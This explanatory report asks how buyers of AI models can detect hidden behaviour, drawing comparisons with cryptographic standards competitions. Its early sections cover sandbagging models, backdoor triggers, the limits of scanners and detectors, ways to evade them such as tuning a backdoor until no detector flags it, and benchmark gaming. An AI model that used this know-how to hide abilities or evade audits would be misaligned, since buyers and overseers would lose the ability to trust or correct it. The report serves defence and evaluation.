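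Training was better at undoing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from a task was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability on that task. A buyer who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore not need to find out whether anyone hid its abilities. But training on other tasks did not work, so a buyer who fears a backdoor with an unknown trigger and effect does not know what example to use.

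Only one blue team tested the models, and there were only a handful of them, so the scores do not estimate how often auditors in general would fail. The red team also trained the hidden behaviour in directly, as a malicious developer might, and a model that picked up such behaviour by accident could be easier to catch. Still, hidden behaviours other than sandbagging can also be hard to detect. In a 2026 study of narrow secret loyalties, black-box auditors who did not know whom the disloyal models favoured could hardly tell those models from ordinary ones.

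### Searching for a trigger

A buyer who has the weights can run programs that look for backdoors. The largest public effort to develop such detectors was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of contests in which teams submitted detectors and NIST helped run them on models the teams had not seen. The contests began with image classifiers and later included language models.

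Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, usually by comparing them with those of models already known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and searches for an input that causes it. It was arguably the most successful method, especially on the larger models, but it takes a lot of computation.

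In a 2024 contest on language models, detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Every backdoor in that contest worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. An unreliable backdoor might still be enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model. In an earlier contest on models that answer questions, though, less reliable backdoors usually lowered the score by less than 0.05.

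Detectors also raised false alarms over flaws that nobody had planted. If most of the cows in an image model's training data are standing on grass, the model may come to rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker could exploit this much like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. A buyer would want to know about them, but finding one doesn't show whether the supplier is honest.

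Reese and colleagues concluded that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. TrojAI had done little work on models with more than seven billion weights.

Within weeks of that report, in February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that avoids much of the guessing. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that someone used to plant the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

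1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and collects the text that the model produces. This often includes pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes with the trigger.
2. It picks out fragments that keep recurring.
3. It runs the model on these fragments and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the output much more predictable, and the network processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
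4. It ranks the fragments as possible triggers and decides whether to flag the model.

The scanner does not need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor too. Nor does it require information about what the backdoor does. According to AI News (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with backdoors that made them write insecure code.

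These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 13. The false alarm rate matters a great deal if backdoors are uncommon. Suppose one in every 1,000 models on a public website has a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A buyer who scanned 1,000 models would then get about 50 false alarms and probably one real detection. According to AI News, the scanner cannot repair a model, so the main option after a warning is to discard it.

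Microsoft states several other limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers of closed models cannot use it. It works best on backdoors whose trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other types. Microsoft tested it only on language models with up to 14 billion weights, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

A trigger based on a topic may be especially hard to recover this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor activated by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. To test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner without running the whole procedure, researchers had the model generate 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one related to the backdoor. The researchers' own method ranked that text second of the 512, but it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book title and would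 not have activated the backdoor.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several search methods on about 800 backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion weights. It assumed that the defender has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model is in a similar position.

The simplest method worked best. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 words and word fragments, one at a time, to around 150 prompts, and checked which most often produced the bad behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. It took about 3.6 million queries per model but did not require access to the weights. However, they had put the real trigger on the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger belonged. A real buyer would not know that position. Trying every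 pair from the same list would also mean testing 576 million candidates.

Three more sophisticated methods, which use the weights to guide the search, never found the trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules whether or not it has a backdoor. Many of the backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which a buyer could treat as a warning sign. Some of the models had no trigger word and instead wrote negatively about a certain famous person whenever that person was relevant.

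Testers who already know the trigger have a much easier job. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Measurements of activity inside the network separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. In TrojAI, simple measurements of the same kind also worked very well on most backdoors. This could help a buyer investigate a suspicious phrase once someone has found it.

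### Evidence from released models

The review *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) found no publicly documented case of a forensic investigation confirming a learned backdoor in a released model. IAPS, however, describes Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek R1 as a successful backdoor. It cites an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim depends largely on the account of the person who planted the text. Even if the claim is correct, an outsider attacked DeepSeek and then publicised the attack.

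A model file can also contain ordinary malware, which runs when somebody loads it. Microsoft treats this as a separate problem, because the malware is in code rather than in the weights, and conventional scanners can search for it.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no released model has a deliberate backdoor. Outsiders cannot scan the weights of closed models, and scanners for open-weight models miss many kinds of tampering.

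## Open competitions

Cryptographers know far more than AI buyers about how often submitted designs fail. They learned much of this from open competitions, where designers must publish their work and rivals have good reasons to attack it.

### How a competition works

NIST chose AES, the hash function SHA-3 and its post-quantum algorithms by broadly the same procedure:

1. It publishes draft criteria and invites comments on them.
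2. It issues a final call, which sets the deadline and the security targets. Submitters have to provide a full specification, working software and their own analysis of possible attacks.
3. It checks that each submission is complete, then publishes it.
4. Anyone may look for weaknesses. People report attacks in papers, at conferences and on a public mailing list, where the submitters can reply.
5. NIST eliminates some candidates and publishes a report on its choices. The remaining teams may make limited changes before the next round.
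6. After the last round, NIST selects one or more designs, publishes a draft standard for comment and then issues the final version.

| | AES | SHA-3 | Post-quantum project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft criteria | January 1997 | January 2007 | August 2016 |
| Submissions due | June 1998 | October 2008 | November 2017 |
| Entries in round 1 | 15 | 51 (of 64 received) | 69 |
| Entries in later rounds | 5 | 14, then 5 | 26, then 15 |
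| Choice | Rijndael, October 2000 | Keccak, October 2012 | Four algorithms, July 2022 |

NIST's post-quantum project continued after 2022 with a fourth round of four other candidates, from which NIST later picked HQC as a second method for agreeing on keys. It expected the HQC standard to take about two years to finish. NIST also opened a separate contest for more digital signature schemes, which let a recipient check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (Moody, 2024) listed the 14 schemes that reached the contest's second round. In December 2025, Liu (2025), also at NIST, was still encouraging people in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* to attack the schemes and find errors in their proofs.

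NIST asks for comments on the criteria first because a mistake in them affects every entry. For SHA-3, it required that one type of attack take 2⁵¹² steps. No attacker could come near even a much smaller number. In his survey of competitions, Bernstein argues that this requirement made SHA-3 considerably larger and slower than necessary, which discouraged people from using it.

### Why rivals attack one another

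A designer who breaks a rival's entry removes a competitor and gets a publishable paper. LUOV and Rainbow, two signature schemes that reached the second round of the post-quantum project, show how this can work. Jintai Ding, one of Rainbow's designers, and three colleagues forged a LUOV signature in under 210 minutes. After Rainbow became a finalist, Ward Beullens, one of LUOV's designers, found a way to recover a Rainbow secret key in an average of 53 hours on an ordinary laptop.

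The specifications were public, so the attackers needed no cooperation from their rivals. Anyone could verify a forged signature by running the scheme's own check on it.

Suspicions are harder to judge. NIST once announced that it had an attack on an entry called pqNTRUSign, then admitted that it had no concrete one. If a standards body eliminated designs on suspicion alone, competitors would have a reason to spread weak suspicions about one another. Bernstein tried to limit this in CAESAR, a competition he organised from 2013 for ciphers that also detect tampering. Its selection committee based its decisions on published analyses and expected submitters to answer them promptly in public. Anyone who lobbied committee members privately risked disqualification.

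Competitions also create a lot of work for a few experts. When a contest has dozens of entries, the experts have little time for each, and they may concentrate on the fastest designs because those seem most likely to win. During the AES contest, European cryptographers complained that the effort spent on the five finalists was very limited compared with the 17 person-years IBM had spent on DES. NIST closed the final comment period nine months after naming the finalists.

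### How often the survivors fail

Many cryptographers consider competitions the safest way to choose an algorithm. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) checked what had happened to the 69 post-quantum submissions by November 2023. He counted a submission as broken if a known attack on its smallest proposed version took less computation than trying every AES-128 key, which NIST estimates takes about 2¹⁴³ basic operations. When it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the submission as unbroken.

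| Group | Submissions | Known to be broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries in round 1 | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries still unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Entries that NIST advanced to round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |

The 28 are original entries, some of which merged, so they do not match the 26 candidates in round 2 exactly.

NIST's selection looks worse than keeping every entry that nobody had broken. Of those entries, NIST advanced 10 of the 12 that later failed, but only 18 of the 36 that did not. Bernstein calculates that a random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of such a result, and suggests that NIST may have weighted speed too heavily.

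The evidence for this is weaker than Bernstein's figure implies. He calculated the chance of getting at least 10 failures among the 28 and also no more than 12 among the 48. A more usual test takes the 12 failures as given and calculates the chance that a random choice of 28 would include at least 10 of them, which is about 4%. Both calculations treat the failures as independent, but they were not, as Bernstein acknowledges. Four of the 10 used closely related mathematics and were broken by the same line of attack, and two more were related designs from one team. Counting each group once leaves six separate failures among the entries that NIST advanced. Bernstein was also an entrant in the project and a persistent critic of NIST. His figures show that the first selection did not filter out weak designs, but they do not establish that it did worse than chance.

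In his survey, Bernstein gives a simple model of the risk that remains at the end. Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publicly breaks a proposal within M months, and p(∞) the probability that somebody ever does. Suppose a body waits 36 months and then picks at random from the proposals that are still unbroken. The probability that its winner is breakable is

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

The top line is the share of all proposals that are breakable but have lasted 36 months. The bottom line is the share of all proposals that have lasted 36 months, whether or not they are breakable.

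In his example, cryptographers break 100 of 1,000 proposals within 36 months and another 10 between 36 and 180 months. If the winner is chosen from the 900 proposals that survive the first 36 months, the chance that it is breakable is at least 10 in 900, or about 1.1%. The chance could be higher, because more failures may appear after 180 months. Cryptographers normally worry about far smaller risks, such as a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance that a user picks a weak key.

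The same formula applies to the real submissions. If NIST had picked a random survivor at the end of round 1, about 13 months after publishing the entries, the chance of picking a breakable design would have been at least 12 in 48, or 25%. Ten of those 12 were broken by the end of 2020, leaving only Rainbow and another entry, SIKE, to be broken later. Waiting until then, 36 months after publication, would have reduced the risk to 2 in 38, or about 5%.

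The results of NIST's post-quantum competition strongly support long competitions with several rounds. None of the three post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024 comes from a submission on Bernstein's list of failures. Rainbow reached the final round but did not become a standard. Dual EC, by contrast, had no rival designers who stood to gain from exposing its weaknesses. Bernstein says he can think of many more failures among algorithms that never entered a competition, but nobody seems to have compared the failure rates systematically.

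A standards body that chooses the fastest surviving design raises its risk if fast designs are more likely to have weaknesses that take years to find. NIST chose Rijndael for AES, although it judged Rijndael's security margin "adequate" and that of another finalist, Serpent, "high". Its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Performance measurements were also unreliable. In one published comparison, Rijndael took 1,276 processor cycles to encrypt a block on a Pentium chip, and in another it took 320.

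Nobody has since found a practical way to break the full AES cipher, so the smaller margin has not mattered so far. But the competition missed a different problem. Fast AES software looks up values in tables at positions that depend on the secret key. Lookup times depend on what the processor already has in its fast memory, and an attacker who measures the delays can work out the key. Rijndael's designers and NIST had both said that such lookups were not vulnerable to timing attacks.

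### The SIKE break

SIKE used isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another. Each user's secret was in effect a path through a vast network of curves, and finding the path from its two ends seemed infeasible. But to let two users arrive at the same key, SIKE also required each to publish where their secret map sent certain points.

In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, two researchers in Belgium, used those extra points to recover the secret. They guessed a small part of the route, used a theorem from 1997 to check the guess, and moved on to the next part. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Decru and another colleague later broke the largest version in 11 seconds. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found a fast attack.

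The method underlying SIKE dated from 2011. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE in a large experiment, and one advertisement for it used the phrase "a decade unscathed". A few weeks before SIKE was broken, NIST had moved it into the fourth round, calling it attractive for its small keys and messages. Judges in a three-year competition would have had no reason to reject it.

SIKE's long survival was weaker evidence of its security than it appeared, because few people knew both the cryptography and the area of pure mathematics used in the attack. The attack relied on extra points that SIKE had always made public. Older isogeny schemes that do not publish such points do not seem vulnerable to it.

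### An adversary behind the submission

The first competition for a public encryption standard involved a powerful adversary, the NSA, from the start. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked the NSA for help before announcing the contest that produced DES. An internal NSA history, which the agency released in parts from 2008 to 2013 after declassification requests, describes a debate about whether to help. A good standard would protect American communications from the Soviet Union, but foreign governments might use it too.

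Once the NSA decided to help, its staff discussed how to limit the damage to its own spying. They considered promoting one influential algorithm that might "drive out competitors", so that the agency would have fewer systems to break. They also asked whether that algorithm could be strong enough to resist everything except a massive search of the keys, but still weak enough to break with a very expensive attack.

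The 1973 call for proposals drew a disappointing response, and the NSA began designing a cipher itself. It then learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was adapting an earlier IBM cipher called Lucifer. The agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked on the design with him. It helped strengthen the cipher's substitution tables and pressed for a shorter key, which led to a compromise of 56 bits. IBM then submitted the resulting cipher.

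In 1978 Tuchman told an interviewer that the NSA "did not dictate a single wire". In 1979 the agency's director, Bobby Inman, publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard to weaken it. Outsiders had noticed the short key, and at a workshop in 1976 Whitfield Diffie proposed a version with a longer one. Industry representatives objected that this could delay manufacturing by a year or two.

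A rule against submissions from the NSA would not have excluded DES, because IBM submitted it. An agency can also secretly pay a consultant or an academic to enter a design or sit on a committee. Budget documents leaked in 2013 describe an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, to covertly influence commercial products, and its goals included influencing standards. A ban on known adversaries mainly removes the participants whose work everyone would have examined most suspiciously.

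CAESAR instead required every team to explain its design choices, analyse how somebody could hide a weakness in a cipher like its own, and state that it had not hidden one. A dishonest team could lie in the statement, but it still had to invent a believable reason for each choice, and experts could challenge those reasons.

A competition also makes sabotage less likely to succeed. The hidden weakness has to go unnoticed by hostile experts for years, and the design has to beat dozens of others. An agency could improve its odds by supporting several entries or by influencing the criteria, as the NSA did with the length of the DES key. An agency that knows an attack nobody else has discovered can also wait for a vulnerable design to do well on its merits.

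### AI and the speed of analysis

AI models can now supply some of the expert labour that competitions lack. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* reports that its contest for additional signature schemes had cut the field from 14 to nine by May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation. One of the nine was HAWK, which NIST liked for its strong performance. In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on the scheme.

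HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice that shrinks the search for the key. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover a key by finding shortest steps between grid points in about n/2 dimensions, where n is HAWK's size setting. The work this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a small test version of HAWK, the expected work to recover the key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions intended for real use remain impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of its appeal.

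According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person guiding the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Human experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack, although it combined mostly well-known ideas. At about $100,000 each, similar efforts on all nine candidates would cost under $1 million in total.

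Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). The designers had already had the result for weeks, so the 17 hours do not measure how long they took to evaluate it.

AI also helped refute a claimed attack on HAWK. In June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) proposed an attack that would have broken the scheme far more completely if four unproven assumptions held. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes building and testing the attack with AI models from two companies, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. The attack guesses repeatedly until one guess works. At size 8, 17 of 2,467 guesses succeeded, and at size 16 none of 51 did. Those 51 failures are weak evidence,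 since even the size-8 success rate would have produced less than one success on average. But a quantity related to the number of guesses needed rose from about 242 to about 87,000. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the error ten days after posting their paper.

Checking can still be slow when nobody can run the attack. Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES with 7 rounds instead of 10, which requires 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, far too many to try. The model found the improvement in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptography expert, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that look right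 than results that are right. Computer-checked proofs help, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means.

AI can also strengthen confidence in a design. Anthropic's November 2026 work on lattices, which included the new quantum attack, consisted of four papers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of them support the security of lattice-based systems.

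AI has already shortened the analysis of individual submissions, but NIST's rounds still last well over a year. In Bernstein's model, faster analysis lets people find breaks before the decision that they would otherwise have found after it, which makes the eventual winner safer. It also makes a design's past survival weaker evidence of security until people have examined the design again with the new tools. Intelligence agencies and criminals can use such tools too, and have no reason to publish what they find.

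### A competition between AI models

A government could run a contest for AI models by the same steps, but rivals would need something specific to attack. South Korea's programme to develop national AI models shows what rivals can do when they have such a target. In August 2025 the country's science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and planned to eliminate some of them at regular intervals. The teams were supposed to build their own models rather than adapt foreign ones.

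Soon after the teams presented their first models, the head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. He had compared certain weights that control the scale of signals inside each network, and found them very similar. He used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

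Upstage responded by presenting its training records in a public session. Critics also pointed out that this comparison can make unrelated models look alike. Developers usually start all these scaling weights at 1, and many remain positive and fairly close together. The lists (1, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 1, 0.9), for example, rise and fall in different places, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. A useful test would first have measured how similar the same weights are in models known to be unrelated.

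A similar comparison led to a firmer result for Naver Cloud, which acknowledged using an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen models. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, citing the originality requirement, and also eliminated NC AI. The programme reproduced an important part of a cryptographic competition, because outsiders with a commercial interest examined published weights, made accusations that others could check, and got one of them wrong in public. But they were testing where a model came from, and their work did not show whether any of the models had a backdoor.

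Even cryptographers can disagree about what counts as a break. The designers of Kyber, which became the standard ML-KEM, estimated that attacking its smallest version would take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ operations, a range that includes NIST's threshold of 2¹⁴³. Cryptographers can at least argue about how many operations one agreed task takes. A contest for AI models would have to replace "no hidden behaviour" with narrower claims.

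For instance, a supplier could claim that at most 1% of the programs its model writes for a public set of tasks contain a flaw from a fixed list, whichever company's name appears in the request. A rival would refute the claim by finding a name that raises the rate to 5%. With 1,000 programs for each name, that would mean about 50 flawed programs instead of 10, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if the rival tried 10,000 names and flagged any result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 trials, about ten harmless names would look suspicious. The organiser should therefore ask for a second test on newly generated programs before accepting that the claim has been refuted.

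Passing would justify trust in a model only on the claims people had tested. To learn how well the testers search, the organiser could secretly plant backdoors in copies of some entries, much as the organisers of TrojAI and the UK sandbagging experiment prepared models for their testers. If the testers found most of the planted backdoors but none in the original, the buyer would have some evidence that the original has no similar backdoors. Finding none in the original would mean very little if they had missed most of the planted ones.

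Rival AI developers have the skills and a commercial motive to do this testing, but they might hold back if an attack on a competitor's model would also work on their own. Competitions may also be too slow. NIST took 28 months from the AES deadline to name a winner, and more than four years in the post-quantum project. An AI developer may release several new models in that time. A buyer could use shorter rounds, but Bernstein's figures suggest how risky an early decision can be. The buyer could also keep testing after choosing a model, if it can still replace that model.

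### Gaming the tests

Publishing the tests for a cipher does little harm, because anyone can read the specification and see whether it treats the test inputs differently from others. But an AI developer can train a model on published questions, or on close copies of them, and nobody can see this directly in the weights. The model then scores well on the test without being equally good at the buyer's work.

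A developer can also enter a different model from the one it sells. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. That version did well, but it had been adjusted for conversation and was not the one people could download. If a model's weights are published, an organiser can prevent this by computing a hash, the short fingerprint described earlier, of the file it tests, so that buyers can check that their copy has the same one.

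Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test or notice that its questions are poor. An organiser can get most of both benefits by changing the order in which it publishes things:

1. It writes the questions and scoring program, and publishes a hash of them without revealing them.
2. Every team hands over its final model, and the organiser publishes a hash of each one.
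3. The organiser runs the test several times, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.
4. It publishes the questions, the scoring program and all the answers.

Anyone can then confirm that the organiser did not change the questions after seeing the models. People with the weights can also repeat the test. The organiser needs new questions for the next round, and must stop them leaking beforehand.

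The developer of a closed model runs it and could change it after the test without telling anyone. An outsider who gets a different result cannot tell whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed. Rivals are also limited to black-box testing. A contest that accepts closed models on these terms can compare their performance, but it gives rivals much less chance to expose a dishonest supplier.

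### The case for and against publishing the weights

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Modern cryptographers follow this rule, which makes open competitions possible. A designer can publish the entire cipher because users protect their messages with keys they choose later.

Supporters of openness in AI can point to similar benefits. The better backdoor scanners need access to a model's weights. One expert's discovery protects every buyer, including those that cannot afford their own tests, and a supplier that expects rivals to examine its model takes a greater risk by hiding something in it. Researchers also need capable models to do the checking. Saarinen calls for powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compares the limits that American companies put on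 such work with the US government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s.

However, a model has no separate key that keeps it safe after publication. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away its safety restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Publishing detectors also helps a dishonest supplier, who can adjust a backdoor until none of them detects it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some simple networks, a backdoor can stay hidden even from testers who have the weights.

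AI companies are now limiting openness in cryptography as well. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's post-quantum standards. They told the US government. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that the companies are not publishing their methods, although they also said that systems can earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Secrecy gives users time to replace vulnerable systems, but outsiders have to rely on the companies and the government to judge which systems are at risk.

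The argument for openness is strongest when outsiders can use their access to discover something, as they did with the origin of the Korean models. It is weaker for hidden loyalties, which current tools may miss even with the weights. A buyer of a powerful closed model could require the supplier to let independent auditors and rival developers examine the weights in a secure facility and publish their conclusions. This would avoid releasing the model, but nobody outside the chosen group could examine the weights or repeat the work. For tasks that open-weight models already do well, such as summarising routine documents, a buyer can limit the competition to those models. Their weights are already public, so inviting everyone to attack them adds little risk.

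## Constants and random choices that outsiders can check

Rivals in an open competition can attack every part of a published design, but they cannot see why the designer picked its fixed numbers, or constants. A designer who knows of an attack nobody else has found could pick constants that make it work. Cryptographers have therefore looked for ways of choosing constants that prevent the designer from doing this.

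### Why designs contain constants

Some constants serve a specific purpose. AES, for example, replaces each byte using a table of 256 constants, the only part of the cipher that linear equations can't describe. Without this table, an attacker could solve for the key with basic algebra. Other constants could have many different values, as long as everyone uses the same ones.

The coefficients of an elliptic curve are an example. NIST's best-known curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, modulo a large prime, and the designer has to pick b. A 256-bit prime allows about 2²⁵⁶ values of b, some of which give weak curves. If the number of points on a curve equals the prime, for instance, an attacker can easily solve the discrete logarithm problem on it. Standards exclude every kind of curve publicly known to be weak. But a designer who had secretly discovered another weak kind could publish a b that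 produces one, and the curve would pass all the public checks.

This differs from the suspected trick with the constant Q in Dual EC, which everyone can understand but nobody can use without the secret number d. Anyone who discovered the same kind of weak curve could exploit it too, unless the weakness also depended on a secret key.

### Ways of choosing a constant openly

The oldest kind of nothing-up-my-sleeve constant comes from a familiar number, such as π, whose digits nobody could have arranged to suit an attack. The hash function MD5 uses the sines of the whole numbers from 1 to 64, and SHA-1 uses the square roots of 2, 3, 5 and 10. Brainpool, a German consortium, derived the primes for its curves from π and the coefficients from e, the base of natural logarithms.

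A designer who takes a constant from π still has to decide which digits to use. In hexadecimal (base 16), π begins 3.243F6A8885A3. A designer who needs eight digits could start after the point and get 243F6A88, or include the leading 3 and get 3243F6A8. Starting from the first 1 in binary gives C90FDAA2. Rounding instead of cutting off the remaining digits changes the first two results to 243F6A89 and 3243F6A9. Any of these five constants would raise no suspicion if it appeared alone in a standard.

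A designer can also put a stated phrase through a hash function and use the output as the constant. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a desired constant to a phrase that produces it, but the designer can try many phrases until one produces a weak constant, then publish only that phrase.

Some designers avoid hashing and take the smallest value that meets published criteria. This sounds as if it leaves only one answer, but the answer depends on the criteria. Consider curves of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, modulo 17. The cofactor of a curve is its number of points divided by the largest prime that divides that number. Standards usually want it to be small, and there are respectable reasons for asking for each of the values below:

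| Required cofactor | Possible reason | Smallest positive b | Points on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches many existing standards | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | Helps users disguise curve points as random data to get past censors | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | Allows one family of convenient formulas | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | Allows another, often faster, family | 1 | 20 |

Public randomness generated after the design is final offers a stronger guarantee. The designer publishes the whole procedure, naming a future event such as a national lottery draw and explaining how to turn the winning numbers into the constant. After the draw, anyone can repeat the calculation. If one constant in a million is weak, the designer has a one in a million chance of getting a weak one, however many procedures they considered beforehand.

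A random draw works only if the designer cannot influence it and has to accept the result. A designer who could cancel the draw on some pretext and wait for another would get extra attempts. A standards body could prevent this by announcing in advance that it will use the first result that passes the public security checks.

### Counting a designer's options

*Failures in NISTs ECC standards* (2016) gives a formula for how much a choice of rules helps a dishonest designer. If a fraction ε of all constants is secretly weak and the designer can choose among N rules, each producing an unrelated constant, the chance that at least one rule gives a weak constant is

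1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

If a fraction ε of constants are weak and a designer can try N rules for generating one, the chance that at least one rule gives a weak constant is about Nε when Nε is small. Suppose that one constant in 2²⁰ (about a million) is weak. A designer with a single rule has about a one in a million chance of getting a weak constant. With 2²⁰ rules to choose from, the chance is about 63%, and with eight times as many it is over 99.9%. The designer then publishes only the rule that worked, with a sensible reason for each step.

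Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) showed that this many plausible rules exist in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a paper written as satirical advice to a saboteur. They had no secret weakness to plant, so they tried instead to make the characters BADA55 appear in a curve's hexadecimal coefficient, which would happen by chance about once in 2¹⁷ attempts.

"How to Manipulate Curve Standards" imitates Brainpool's method, which hashes digits of a familiar number together with a counter and raises the counter until a curve passes the security checks. The paper starts with 17 familiar numbers and their reciprocals, which gives about 34 options. It then counts about three ways to extract the digits, 10 variants of a respected hash function, nine ways to attach the counter, 12 combinations of input length and byte order, and eight ways to get two coefficients from one starting value. Together,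 these choices allow almost 900,000 different procedures.

Bernstein and colleagues tried roughly 2²⁰ such procedures in a few hours on a computer cluster, and quite a few of the results contained BADA55. They generated one of their published curves from the cosine of 1, using the newest standard hash function at its highest security level. The procedure is simpler than Brainpool's, and apart from the BADA55, nothing about the curve looks suspicious.

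They also counted the options under other rules:

| Rule for choosing the curve | Options | Rarest weakness a designer could realistically target |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of an unexplained seed | As many as the designer can afford to compute | 1 in 2³² in their demonstration |
| Hash of digits from a familiar number | 2²⁰ tried, more than 2³⁰ available | About 1 in a million, or 1 in a billion with all the options |
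| Smallest coefficient that meets the criteria | 294,912 | About 1 in 300,000 |
| Fastest curve that meets the criteria | Fewer than 960 | About 1 in 1,000 |

A designer who must choose the curve with the smallest coefficient still has many options, because the possibilities multiply with choices such as the security level, the size and form of the prime, the shape of the curve and the cofactor. Requiring the fastest curve leaves far fewer options, because anyone can measure speed, and a rival who finds a faster curve can refute the designer's claim. But the designer can still argue about which security requirements a curve must meet before its speed counts.

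Some of these counts depend on a judgement about what the public would accept. Bernstein and colleagues based theirs on constants that had already appeared in standards without complaint, and they deliberately left out many possibilities. They do not claim that anyone has sabotaged a curve this way, and they know of no proposal that reduces a designer's options to a single curve.

An explanation protects users only if someone checks it. When Bernstein and colleagues, who call themselves the BADA55 Research Team, ran the procedure in Brainpool's 2005 standard, it produced Brainpool's own curves only at the largest size. A later Brainpool document gave a slightly different procedure that did produce the curves. The team found no earlier public mention of the mismatch. It looks like a clerical error, but it means that for years people praised the curves as checkable without checking them. Brainpool's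 method also hashed some of the same inputs twice. As a result, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of one coefficient of its 256-bit curve are also the first 24 digits of the other. On its website, the team quotes Johannes Merkle, one of the people behind the later document, calling this repetition "unfortunate".

### The seeds of the NIST curves

The NIST curves, which help to secure much of the web, come with less explanation than Brainpool's. When NIST published them in 2000, it included a 160-bit number called a seed for each curve. Anyone can check a curve by hashing its seed with SHA-1, turning the output into a number c, and confirming that b²c = −27 modulo the prime. This confirms that the coefficient b came from the seed, but not how many seeds somebody tried first, although an American banking standard described the method as selecting a curve "verifiably at random".

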